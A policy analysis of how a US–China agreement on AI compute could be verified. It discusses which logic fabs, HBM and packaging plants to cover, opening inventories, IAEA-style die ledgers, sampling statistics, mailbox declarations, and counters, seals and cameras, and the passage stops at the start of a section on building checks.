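The list of relevant fabs will keep changing. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects its successor to use a 1.6-nanometre process in 2028. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in April that the company was converting some 5-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometres. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), he also expected new 3-nanometre production in southern Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. An agreement that named particular fabs would need to update its list about every two years.

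Moving production to a new fab is slow. Wei said that a foundry needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to reach mass production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests monitoring industrial construction to detect new fabs, and the long lead times would give inspectors a good chance of noticing one.

Samsung and Intel belong on the list even if they make few AI dies, because a designer could move its orders to another existing fab sooner than a new one could be built. Nvidia's annual report names Samsung as a foundry alongside TSMC, and Intel is trying to win more outside customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

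SMIC owns most of the known capacity in China. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls it the country's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. Its advanced lines are in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

SMIC's published accounts would not help inspectors separate AI dies from other dies. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) gives the company's sales breakdown, which has categories for smartphones, computers, consumer electronics, wearables, and industrial and automotive chips, but none for AI. SMIC's managers talk about "AI-related chips", but Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026) reports that in November they used the phrase for power, specialty memory and controller chips.

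China may soon have a second producer of advanced chips. In March, Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huali, part of the Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7-nanometre process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali planned to reach a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Its website still listed Fab 6 as a maker of 22- and 28-nanometre chips, so an agreement that covered only fabs already known to make advanced chips would have missed it.

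Even a small fab matters at China's current scale. With 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, 3,000 wafers a month would give 576,000 good dies a year, enough for 288,000 two-die chips. That is more than the 240,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can build with Chinese HBM in 2026. The agreement should therefore also cover fabs one or two generations behind, though occasional visits to confirm that they still make older products may be enough.

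### Memory plants

Three companies make almost all HBM outside China. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая* (2026) cites market shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. All three also make large amounts of ordinary memory, so counting their wafers would be a poor way to measure their output of memory for AI. The best place to count HBM is the line where workers bond the dies into stacks, because most ordinary memory never goes there.

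CXMT's HBM would be easier to monitor at its new packaging plant than at its fabs. The company runs three fabs that can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. In Epoch AI's model, only 30,000 wafers a month go to HBM by the end of 2026, so inspectors at the fabs would have to pick out about one wafer in ten. The new plant in Shanghai, due to open by the end of the year, will handle only HBM stacking and packaging.

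Other Chinese companies could stack memory. Patel and colleagues report that the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to turn CXMT's wafers into HBM, a job that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do themselves. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line in Wuhan since early 2024. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there, although Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

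Ordinary memory lines can also be converted to make HBM. In 2025 Patel and colleagues thought CXMT lacked the tools for this conversion but would inevitably get them. The agreement would need to cover purchases of those tools as well as the plants that already make HBM.

### Packaging plants and test houses

TSMC has roughly 90% of the market for advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. Wallstreetcn's *量产与动工同月落地* (2026) reports that TSMC's packaging plants are in six parts of Taiwan. Inspectors could recognise most AI chips there by the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the logic dies, since phone processors do not have these stacks.

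The agreement would have to list individual buildings and production lines, because a site's name does not always show what is made there. At TSMC's new packaging complex in Chiayi, equipment suppliers expect the first plants to work mainly on Apple's chips and add CoWoS later. The plants' status is also unclear. Taiwan's science minister said in July that the first plant was in mass production, according to Dünya's *TSMC 9.3 milyar dolara iki yeni tesis kuruyor*, whereas Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC was still installing equipment and expected stable production in 2027. Reports of the minister's remarks also differ on how many more plants will be built. AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) gives two, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) gives three.

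Companies can add packaging capacity much faster than they can build fabs. TSMC plans to increase CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or nineteenfold in five years. It has also signed a ten-year contract to use the packaging and testing services of Amkor, a large contract packaging company, and there are plans for two packaging plants in Arizona. TSMC's next packaging method, CoPoS, should enter production within a few years, so the agreement should define packaging by what it joins together rather than by the name CoWoS.

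Test houses are less suitable as a control point, even though the final test decides which packages count as chips. Testing needs far less specialised equipment than fabrication, and a company that wanted to hide chips could install them in a data centre and see which ones worked. Test records would still help check packaging records, but inspectors would not need to be at every test house.

### Makers of lithography machines

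The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. ASML's delivery records for EUV machines would identify the fabs that could use the same method. Those records would not be enough for China, because SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older immersion machines. According to Patel and colleagues, one suitable immersion model was still legal to sell to China in 2025, even to some SMIC plants. Many fabs use immersion machines for ordinary chips, so delivery records for them would show inspectors which fabs to check but not how many AI dies those fabs make.

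The number of machines can also overstate output. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said early in 2026 that some equipment would stand idle that year because the company had been unable to buy the supporting tools.

Sales records from Japanese toolmakers would help with memory plants, since these toolmakers sell CXMT the equipment for making vertical connections through HBM dies. But Patel and colleagues warn that tools can reach China through third countries. Huali's 7-nanometre work also already uses equipment from domestic suppliers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Dutch and Japanese sales records would reveal less about Chinese fabs the longer an agreement lasted.

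### The plants on each side

The tables list the main candidates. Several entries for China rest on anonymous sources, whereas TSMC has announced most of its own plans.

**US-aligned supply chain**

| Stage | Company and place | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC, Taiwan | Main producer; more 3-nanometre lines due in 2027 | Focus Taiwan |
| Logic | TSMC, Arizona | First fab in production; second due to receive tools in late 2026 and third in September 2027; fourth at site preparation | Chen (see below) |
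| Logic | TSMC, Japan | 3-nanometre production due in 2028 | Focus Taiwan |
| Logic | Samsung | Named by Nvidia as a foundry | *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* |
| Logic | Intel | Seeking more outside customers | *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | In production; stacking lines to be declared | CNews |
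| Packaging | TSMC, six parts of Taiwan | In production and expanding | Wallstreetcn |
| Packaging and test | Amkor and TSMC, Arizona | Two packaging plants planned; permit application made for the first | Wallstreetcn |

**Chinese supply chain**

| Stage | Company and place | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC: Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing | In production | Tom's Hardware |
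| Logic | Huali Fab 6, Shanghai | 7-nanometre process in preparation in March | Reuters |
| Logic | PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, both linked to Huawei | Building pilot lines | Tom's Hardware |
| Memory | CXMT: two fabs in Hefei, one in Beijing | In production | Tom's Hardware |
| Memory | CXMT, Shanghai fab with HBM lines | Under construction; volume production due in 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
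| HBM stacking | CXMT, Shanghai | Under construction; due by the end of 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| HBM | XMC, Wuhan | Line under construction; no confirmed production | Tom's Hardware |
| Packaging | JCET and Tongfu | Building HBM stacking capacity in 2025 | Patel and colleagues |

The Arizona entries come from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

### Packaging plants or logic fabs first

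There is a good case for starting with packaging plants. On the US-aligned side, one company does most of the packaging at a handful of sites. Inspectors would see whole chips, including the memory that determines much of their value. They would also learn less than they would in a chip factory about how TSMC or SMIC makes transistors, which is probably what each company most wants to hide.

The main objection to covering only packaging plants is that packaging is easier to duplicate than fabrication. A state could send some of its dies to a second, undeclared packaging plant, or store them until it left the agreement. China has several packaging firms that could do the work. Suppose a fab makes one million good dies for a two-die chip and sends 800,000 of them to a covered packaging plant. Inspectors there would see at most 400,000 chips and have no reason to suspect that the other 200,000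 dies existed.

Monitoring only the fab would reveal all one million dies, enough for at most 500,000 chips. It would not show how many chips the country had built or what memory they contained. It could also require more sensitive access if inspectors had to follow wafers through the production line.

The best arrangement is probably to count chips at packaging plants and, from the start, to count good dies as they leave the fabs or the companies that cut and test the fabs' wafers. A hidden packaging plant is useless without dies, and inspectors could count dies at the exit without seeing the fab's machines. If negotiators could agree only on packaging at first, the lack of die counts would be a more serious problem in China, where stored dies and a more scattered packaging industry make evasion easier.

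### Stored dies and the opening inventory

Counting dies as they leave the fabs would miss dies already in storage. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, reportedly through an intermediary and in violation of US export controls. They expected Huawei to use up these dies by about June 2026, but their shipment figures are also consistent with many being left over.

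They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs and a fifth of packages failed, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies over the two years. If all of those dies came from TSMC, Huawei would have had about 440,000 TSMC dies left at the end of 2025. If half came from SMIC, it would have had about 1.7 million left. At the same packaging yield, Huawei could make roughly 180,000 910Cs from the smaller stock or 670,000 from the larger.

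Those chips would also need memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI assumes in its modelling that Huawei will use up the last of its stockpile in 2026, but nobody outside China has been able to check this by inspecting the warehouses.

An agreement therefore needs an opening inventory, in which each side declares everything it has in the production chain on the day monitoring begins. It should include finished wafers, good dies, HBM stacks, unfinished packages and completed chips that have not been sold, wherever their owners keep them. Without this inventory, a country that produced more chips than its new dies could account for could say it had used old stock, and inspectors could not prove otherwise.

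Beijing would need the same information about US-aligned production. If US-aligned output is nine million B300-equivalents a year, each month's worth of unfinished chips amounts to 750,000 B300-equivalents. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026, converted to the same unit.

Companies in third countries could help check China's declaration. TSMC should know how many Ascend dies it made, and Samsung should know how much HBM it sold to Chinese customers and their distributors. Their records would show what China received, but inspectors would still have to find out what China had used.

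The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in between. A long gap between signing a compute agreement and taking the inventory would give both countries a similar reason to build up hidden stocks. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring production and sales records for the preceding year or two.

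### Fabs with unclear owners and chips without HBM

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to hide. Even if that is true, outsiders may know that a building is a fab without knowing who controls it or what it makes. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reports claims that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts, though Huawei denies them.

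One of the alleged partners is SwaySure, a memory company in Shenzhen. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a joint project with Huawei and the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst who doubts that SwaySure's planned 28-nanometre line could make HBM. Inspectors would not have to determine who owns such plants if the agreement covered every fab with the necessary equipment and made the host government responsible for declaring each one.

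Chips without HBM create a different gap because they may not need CoWoS-like packaging, so more plants could assemble them. Some chips for running trained models use the kind of memory found in phones, and at least one company is trying to bond ordinary memory directly to the processor. Specialists cannot always tell from the outside whether a chip uses HBM. Tom's Hardware describes the memory on Huawei's Ascend 950PR as HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this, partly because the memory is too far from the logic dies in a purported photograph.

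If Epoch AI is right, inspectors who looked only for HBM would miss half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. They would have to find the 950PR by its logic die, which is another reason to include the fabs. Because the 950DT shares that die, only packaging records would show how many of each chip Huawei had made.

### Why equal numbers of plants would not mean equal coverage

Each country could open three of its own logic sites. China could open SMIC's sites in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, which account for most of its known 7-nanometre capacity. The United States could open TSMC's first three fabs in Arizona, but only one was producing chips in mid-2026.

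Covering only the plants on American soil would leave out much of the US chip supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* repeats a 2021 estimate that 92% of leading-edge logic production was in Taiwan. TSMC's existing advanced packaging plants are also there, and two South Korean companies supply about 83% of HBM. China has nearly all of its own supply chain on its territory, apart from foreign components and tools.

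Reasonable coverage of US-aligned output would therefore require cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan is the most important, and its status makes the legal route harder. South Korea would be needed for memory, Japan for TSMC's future fab and toolmakers' records, and the Netherlands for ASML's records. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not automatically bind any of them. American chip designers could require their suppliers to provide production records as a condition of purchase, but this alone would give Beijing no right to check the records inside a plant.

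The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix run some of their largest memory plants in China. An agreement that assigned plants by the nationality of their owners would count these as part of the US-aligned supply chain, even though Beijing controls access to them. It would be simpler to make each government responsible for access to the plants on its territory, and to assign the chips to a side separately, according to who designed them.

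Negotiators could aim for equal shares of output instead of equal numbers of plants, but this would also favour the US-aligned side. If inspectors covered 90% of US-aligned packaging, the uncovered tenth could be 900,000 B300-equivalents a year. The same percentage in China would leave about 23,000 uncovered, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. To leave equally small amounts of computing power unmonitored, the two countries would have to accept very different lists of plants, with much more complete coverage on the US-aligned side.

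## Production declarations and how to check them

Once negotiators have settled the list of plants and the opening inventory, each side would have to file production declarations, which are formal statements of what every covered plant received, made, scrapped, stored and shipped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar global registry, in which chipmakers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, and auditors would check the reports on scheduled and surprise visits. The nearest working model is the accounting system that the IAEA uses for uranium and plutonium. Much of that system would apply to chips and could fill part of the annex on monitoring methods that Scher and colleagues left unwritten in their draft treaty.

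### A ledger of good dies

The simplest ledger follows good dies, meaning those that passed their test on the wafer. For each month,

discrepancy = opening stock + good dies made − dies packaged − dies scrapped − closing stock

The discrepancy should be zero, apart from counting errors. Suppose a company begins the month with 40,000 good dies, makes 300,000, packages 280,000, breaks 5,000 in handling and ends with 55,000. Both sides of the account come to 340,000. If inspectors find only 45,000 dies in storage, the company has to explain what happened to the other 10,000. Dies that it buys from or ships to other firms would add lines to the account.

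The IAEA uses the same equation and calls the discrepancy "material unaccounted for". When uranium is a powder or gas, the agency expects some discrepancy because instruments are imprecise. When it is in separate objects, such as finished fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and the agency investigates any other result. Dies, HBM stacks and packages are also separate objects, so in principle a chip ledger can be more exact than most nuclear ones.

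Chip counts would need to be more precise than nuclear material accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for a uranium fuel plant is an uncertainty of 0.3%, measured as a standard deviation, and a common test treats any discrepancy smaller than two standard deviations as ordinary error. If inspectors applied that test to US-aligned output of nine million B300-equivalents a year, they would dismiss a gap of up to 54,000, nearly a quarter of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

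Separate accounts for each stage would make discrepancies easier to trace. IAEA guidance for fuel plants describes three accounts, for incoming material, processing and finished fuel. This keeps processing losses separate from discrepancies in deliveries. A chip ledger could have four accounts, for wafers in the fab, the die test, stored dies and packaging. The fab and storage accounts should balance exactly once the company has recorded breakages. Only the die test and the final test depend on a judgement about which parts work.

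### Why yield needs the closest checking

As in the outside estimates, the entry for good dies made is the product of wafers, dies per wafer and yield. A hypothetical fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each wafer and a true yield of 50%, makes 300,000 good dies a month. If it declares a yield of 45%, it reports 270,000 and hides 30,000. Over a year it hides 360,000 dies, enough for 180,000 chips with two dies each if every package works, or 144,000 at a packaging yield of 80%. If inspectors miss 0.1% of the wafers, they overlook ten wafers a month, or about 300 good dies, which is a hundredth of what the false yield hides.

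A fab could hide diverted dies from the balance equation by recording them as defective. If it had 300,000 bad dies, it could report 330,000, send the 30,000 good ones to a secret packaging plant, and still show a discrepancy of zero. The IAEA warns that nuclear operators can similarly use entries for waste and discarded material to bring the balance to any value they like, unless inspectors confirm that those entries are genuine.

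Inspectors would therefore have to check the scrap. If the fab had to keep its rejected dies, a simple count would show that the hypothetical store was 30,000 dies short. The operator could replace the missing dies with worthless substitutes, but these would make up one in eleven of the stored dies. An inspector who could recognise a substitute would need to examine only 32 dies at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Genuine rejects from an earlier month would be much harder to recognise as substitutes, so each die would need a mark or record linking it to a position on a particular wafer.

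Keeping scrap dies is cheap because they are small and have little commercial value. After a saw cuts the wafer, the dies usually sit on an adhesive film, and a machine picks off the good ones and leaves the rest. Inspectors could count the empty positions on a sample of used films and compare the result with the declared yield. They could then watch the operator crush the remaining dies.

The agreement would also have to define a good die. Designers often build in spare circuits, so a die with a fault in one part may still work with that part switched off. A fab could honestly reject such a die for its best product and later sell it in a cheaper one. Unless the ledger has an entry for partly working dies, a state could stockpile them while recording them as scrap.

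Inspectors could check the declared yield of an AI die against the yields of other products, but this would expose only large understatements. By the formula for random defects, a phone die one-sixth the size of the AI die should have a yield of 89.1% when the AI die's is 50%, and 87.5% when the AI die's is 45%. Real production lines do not follow the formula closely enough for a difference of 1.6 percentage points to prove anything. If the AI die's true yield were 50%, the check could therefore expose a declared yield of 20% but not one of 45%.

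Outside forecasts are no better for checking declared yields. Patel and colleagues consider their yield assumptions for SMIC conservative and think the company could exceed them as its process matures. They also note that a small improvement in yield would let SMIC make many more Ascend dies without allocating more wafers to Huawei. A state could exploit this by declaring its yield honestly in the first year and then repeating that figure as the true yield rose. Yield is the most important entry in the ledger, but access to it is among the hardest to negotiate because chipmakers guard it closely.

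### Unfinished stock

A wafer that has entered the fab but is not yet a chip belongs in the opening or closing stock, and slower production makes that stock larger. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026).

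At a steady 10,000 wafers a month, an eight-month process has 80,000 wafers' worth of work in progress and a three-month process has 30,000. At 30 good dies per wafer, that work would yield 2.4 million and 900,000 good dies, so a 1% counting error would amount to 24,000 dies in the first case and 9,000 in the second. American inspectors checking Ascend production would therefore face more uncertainty about unfinished work than Chinese inspectors checking a TSMC line of the same size.

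A state could also lie about the production time. If the process took seven months and the state declared eight, it could explain a missing month's output, or 300,000 good dies, by saying that the dies were still in the line. This would work only once because later output would arrive on schedule. To prevent it, the ledger should record the start date of each batch of wafers. Inspectors could then pick some batches that ought to be in the line and ask to see them.

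The IAEA usually verifies a nuclear fuel plant's inventory once a year, and it suggests designing plants so that process equipment can be emptied first. A full inventory would be awkward at a fab, which runs around the clock and could not empty an eight-month line for an inspection. Inspectors would instead have to record the plant's list of batches at one moment, choose a random sample and find those batches while production continued.

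### How many batches to check

An agreement has to define what inspectors are trying to detect before anyone can decide how much they should check. At plants that make low-enriched uranium, the IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year. A compute agreement would likewise need to set a quantity of chips, a deadline and a probability of detection.

Wafers usually move through a fab in lots of up to 25, so the hypothetical fab finishes 400 lots a month. The formula for sampling a chip register also works for lots. If a share p of them have false declarations, n random checks find at least one with probability

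P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When 5% of lots are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance. The number rises steeply as the share falls.

| Share of lots falsified | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula treats each check as a fresh draw from a very large number of lots. In a small population, inspectors who never check the same lot twice need slightly fewer. The IAEA has a formula for that case:

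n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of lots, D is the number a cheat would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of the false ones. If 20 of 400 lots are false, checking 56 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The parties can base the number of inspections on how many hidden chips they want to be able to detect. For example, they might want a 90% chance of detecting 50,000 hidden two-die chips in a year. Those chips need 100,000 good dies, and each lot has about 750, so a state that hid whole lots would have to hide 134 of the year's 4,800. Inspectors would need to check 82 lots a year, or about seven a month.

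This calculation assumes that inspectors choose lots at random from all those produced, and that the host cannot predict which lots they will choose or correct a declaration after finding out. It also assumes that inspectors recognise every false declaration they examine. If they recognise only half, the 5% case requires 119 checks instead of 59.

The last assumption is the weakest because a cheat can choose how to spread the falsification. To hide 30,000 dies a month, the fab could hide 40 complete lots or understate the yield of all 400 by five percentage points. A physical count would easily reveal a missing lot. If the fab understated yield, every lot's declaration would be false, so checking a single lot could expose it, but only if the inspector could establish that the lot had 750 good dies instead of the declared 675. The IAEA has a similar problem with uranium containers, and uses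 quick measurements to look for containers missing most of their uranium and slower, more precise ones to look for small shortages. A chip inspectorate would likewise need many quick counts and a few thorough checks of yield.

Honest mistakes would create false alarms. If clerical errors affected 1% of lots, 59 checks would find at least one error about 45% of the time. The parties would need a procedure for correcting small errors and would have to watch for errors that tended in one direction. The IAEA adds up discrepancies over successive periods for this reason. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve months, whereas a plant that removes 300 dies every month is 3,600 short after a year.

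The number of checks needed also depends on the size of each side's output. To have a 95% chance of detecting 100,000 hidden B300-equivalents a year, China would need about 269 random checks if US-aligned output were nine million. The United States would need only six if Chinese output were 230,000. If both governments were allowed the same number of checks, they would therefore have very different chances of detecting the same amount of hidden computing power.

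### Comparing one plant's records with another's

Checks at a single plant are stronger when inspectors can compare its declarations with those of its suppliers and customers. If a fab reports that it shipped 270,000 dies, the packaging plant should report receiving 270,000. The IAEA matches shipments with receipts this way and sends states the results every six months. Chip records are electronic and the goods are countable, so an inspectorate could do this weekly.

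Matching shipments alone would not expose the false yield, because the fab would leave the hidden dies out of its shipping records and send them to an undeclared plant. Inspectors could also check the memory supply. For a chip built like the B300, the declared 270,000 dies would make 135,000 packages, which need 1.08 million HBM stacks. The 30,000 hidden dies would need another 120,000 stacks every month, so the state would have to falsify the memory maker's ledger by 10% as well. If the chips used interposers, it would also have to hide 15,000 of those.

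Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for one million of Huawei's 910C chips and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to ship far fewer because memory was running out. On that forecast, an accurate ledger would have shown a very large stock of unpackaged dies at the end of the year. The surplus would not have been evidence of cheating, but inspectors would have needed to see the dies in storage to know that nobody had secretly packaged them.

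The comparison works less well for chips without HBM, because a missing quantity of the common memory used in phones or graphics cards would be hard to notice.

Comparing records also assumes that the plants do not coordinate false ones. On the US-aligned side, TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron are separate companies under different governments, so they would find it hard to coordinate. In China, one government has authority over the fabs, the memory makers and the packaging firms, so consistent records would be weaker evidence of honesty than equally consistent records from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

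Plants could also lend each other stock to hide shortages, so inspectors might count the same trays of dies at one warehouse on Monday and at another on Thursday. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting both sites at the same time or within a short period. Serial numbers on trays and packages would help if the operator could not copy them.

### Mailbox declarations

Random checks are of little use if the operator can wait until inspectors arrive and then write an accurate declaration for whichever items they choose. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes how some nuclear plants prevent this with a "mailbox", a secure, tamper-resistant computer in which the operator enters the plant's status every day. The operator agrees to keep each item on site for a fixed time after declaring it. Inspectors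 arrive at random, open the mailbox and compare that day's declarations with the items they find.

The operator has to commit to every declaration before knowing which ones inspectors will check. A sample from a few visits can then support a conclusion about the whole year's production, including items that passed through between visits. For chips, the fab would enter each lot when it started, add the number of good dies after testing, and record each later shipment. A time stamp would prevent anyone from rewriting the yield afterwards, and a cryptographic commitment could fix an entry before the other side could read it.

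Fewer inspections mean longer waits for the operator. Boyer and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a medium-sized uranium enrichment plant, using a 50% chance of detection as the target.

| Random inspections a year | Days that each cylinder stays on site |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to about 200, so a cylinder has roughly an even chance of being on site during an inspection. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 inspections would suit both the agency and the operator.

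A two-week wait would cost chipmakers far more than it costs uranium plants. If production were nine million B300-equivalents a year, about 345,000 would be waiting at any time. They would be worth about $16 billion at the $45,800 that the Institute for Progress assumed for a Blackwell chip, and financing them at 5% interest would cost some $800 million a year. Applying the waiting period to dies would be cheaper, and dies often sit in storage before packaging anyway. Scrap could be held for months at almost no cost, and it is also where evidence of a falsely declared yield would be found.

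Chips take a long time to make, which would help inspectors catch undeclared production. In Boyer and colleagues' example, an enrichment plant needs 19 days to make a significant amount of undeclared uranium, so inspectors need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of being there during that time. If an undeclared lot of wafers spent 60 days in a fab, four random visits a year would give inspectors about the same chance of being there. They would still have to pick the lot out from thousands of other wafers, so the true chance of detection would be lower.

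There is good evidence that mailbox inspections are practical. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a large Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States. Staff declared incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies each day, and IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits to measure both. The inspectors usually came straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. According to the IAEA, such inspections have since become typical for checking deliveries at plants that make fuel from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. Operators normally report receipts and shipments on the day they happen.

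It is less certain how well the method catches cheating. The detection rates in Boyer and colleagues' study are calculations, and a trial at a cooperative American company could show only that the routine worked. Surprise inspections would also be harder between rivals. An American team that had to apply for visas and fly to Shanghai would give its hosts days of warning, so the inspectors would need to live near the plants or hold permission to enter at any time.

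The wider record of nuclear accounting is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. The accounting may have deterred them and others, or states may have preferred to build secret facilities. If accurate ledgers also deterred diversion from declared chip plants, a government that wanted to cheat would turn to an undeclared fab.

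## Counters, seals, cameras and gates

Random inspections check a plant's declarations only on particular days. Instruments that stay in the plant could cover the time between visits, and would matter most if visits stopped. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

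### Counters on the production line

Chip plants already count wafers, dies and packages for their own purposes. In a modern fab, each lot of wafers travels between machines in a closed carrier. When a carrier reaches a machine, a reader identifies it and a sensor checks which slots hold wafers. The machine then reports each step to the factory's central software, usually through an industry standard called SECS/GEM.

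An outside device on that connection could read the reports, but the connection also carries commands, such as which process to run, so no fab would want a foreign government's device there. Many newer machines have a second connection, called Interface A, which only supplies data, and a one-way link could let the data out without letting anything in. However, the operator would still run the equipment that produces the data and could alter the data to hide wafers.

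A sealed counter would need its own sensor, such as a light beam or a small camera that reads the code on each wafer as it enters the machine. It would also have to be fast. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour spends 22.5 seconds on each, so a counter that added one second per wafer would cut output by about 4%.

Every wafer must go through lithography to become chips, so counters on lithography machines could help inspectors estimate a fab's output. Inspectors would have to divide the total by the number of exposures per wafer, which runs into the dozens and which the operator could overstate. Suppose the hypothetical fab in the previous section, which finishes 10,000 wafers a month, exposes each wafer 70 times, so the counters record 700,000 exposures a month. If the operator claimed that each wafer needed 75, the same total would imply only 9,333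 wafers, and the operator could hide the other 667. Fabs also have legitimate reasons to repeat some exposures, such as correcting mistakes, which would make the total harder to interpret.

Counting a single layer would avoid most of this problem. Each layer has its own mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, and different products use different masks. A counter that identified one mask for each AI product would count each AI wafer about once and exclude phone chips made on the same machine. Inspectors would still need to check occasionally that the operator had not relabelled the masks.

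Counting wafers as they enter the production line and again as they leave for testing would be simpler, but it would not show how many dies work. A counter on the test machine would not reliably show this either, because the operator writes the test program and could set it to reject working dies.

The machine that picks good dies off a cut wafer is a more useful place for a counter. If the fab in the earlier example picked all 300,000 of its good dies and declared only 270,000, the counter would show the difference. To avoid the counter, the fab would have to send whole wafers, or the adhesive films with the dies still attached, to an undeclared plant. Those wafers or films should then be missing from the wafer count or the scrap store.

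Operators at packaging plants and test houses often retest packages that fail, so a counter on the final test would count some chips twice. Many processors have a permanent serial number that a test machine can read electronically. The counter should record how many different serial numbers it reads rather than how many tests the machine runs.

### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container since the last inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals in each of 2019 and 2020. One traditional type is a metal cap with random scratches inside, which inspectors photograph before use and check against the photograph afterwards. Electronic seals also record the time of each opening. No seal can show what was in a container when it was sealed, so inspectors have to check the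 contents first.

Seals work best on things that should stay where they are, such as rejected dies awaiting destruction, reserves of HBM and machines that are out of use. Staff open a working die store many times a day, so an electronic seal there would only provide a list of openings to compare with the declared movements. On unused machines, it would be better to seal the opening for wafers than the power switch, because some machines need power or a vacuum even when idle. The main drawback for the plant is delay, because the operator would have to wait for an inspector before restarting a sealed machine. That might take an hour if inspectors lived nearby and several days if they had to fly in.

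Cameras are better suited to doors and loading docks in constant use. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, lists them as portal equipment. A camera monitoring spent nuclear fuel can take a picture every few minutes because moving a heavy fuel container takes longer than that. But someone can pick up a tray of dies in seconds, so cameras in a die store would have to record continuously.

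Cameras cannot show what is inside a closed box, and the host might tamper with the pictures. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate remote video inspections of data centres as less effective than visits, partly because an operator could stage the scene or fake the video with AI. Footage from a fixed camera that digitally signed each image would be harder to fake, although the inspecting side would need proof that the camera itself was trustworthy. Cameras in the production area would also record which machines the plant uses and how it arranges them, so exits and storerooms are less sensitive places for cameras.

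### Checks of the building

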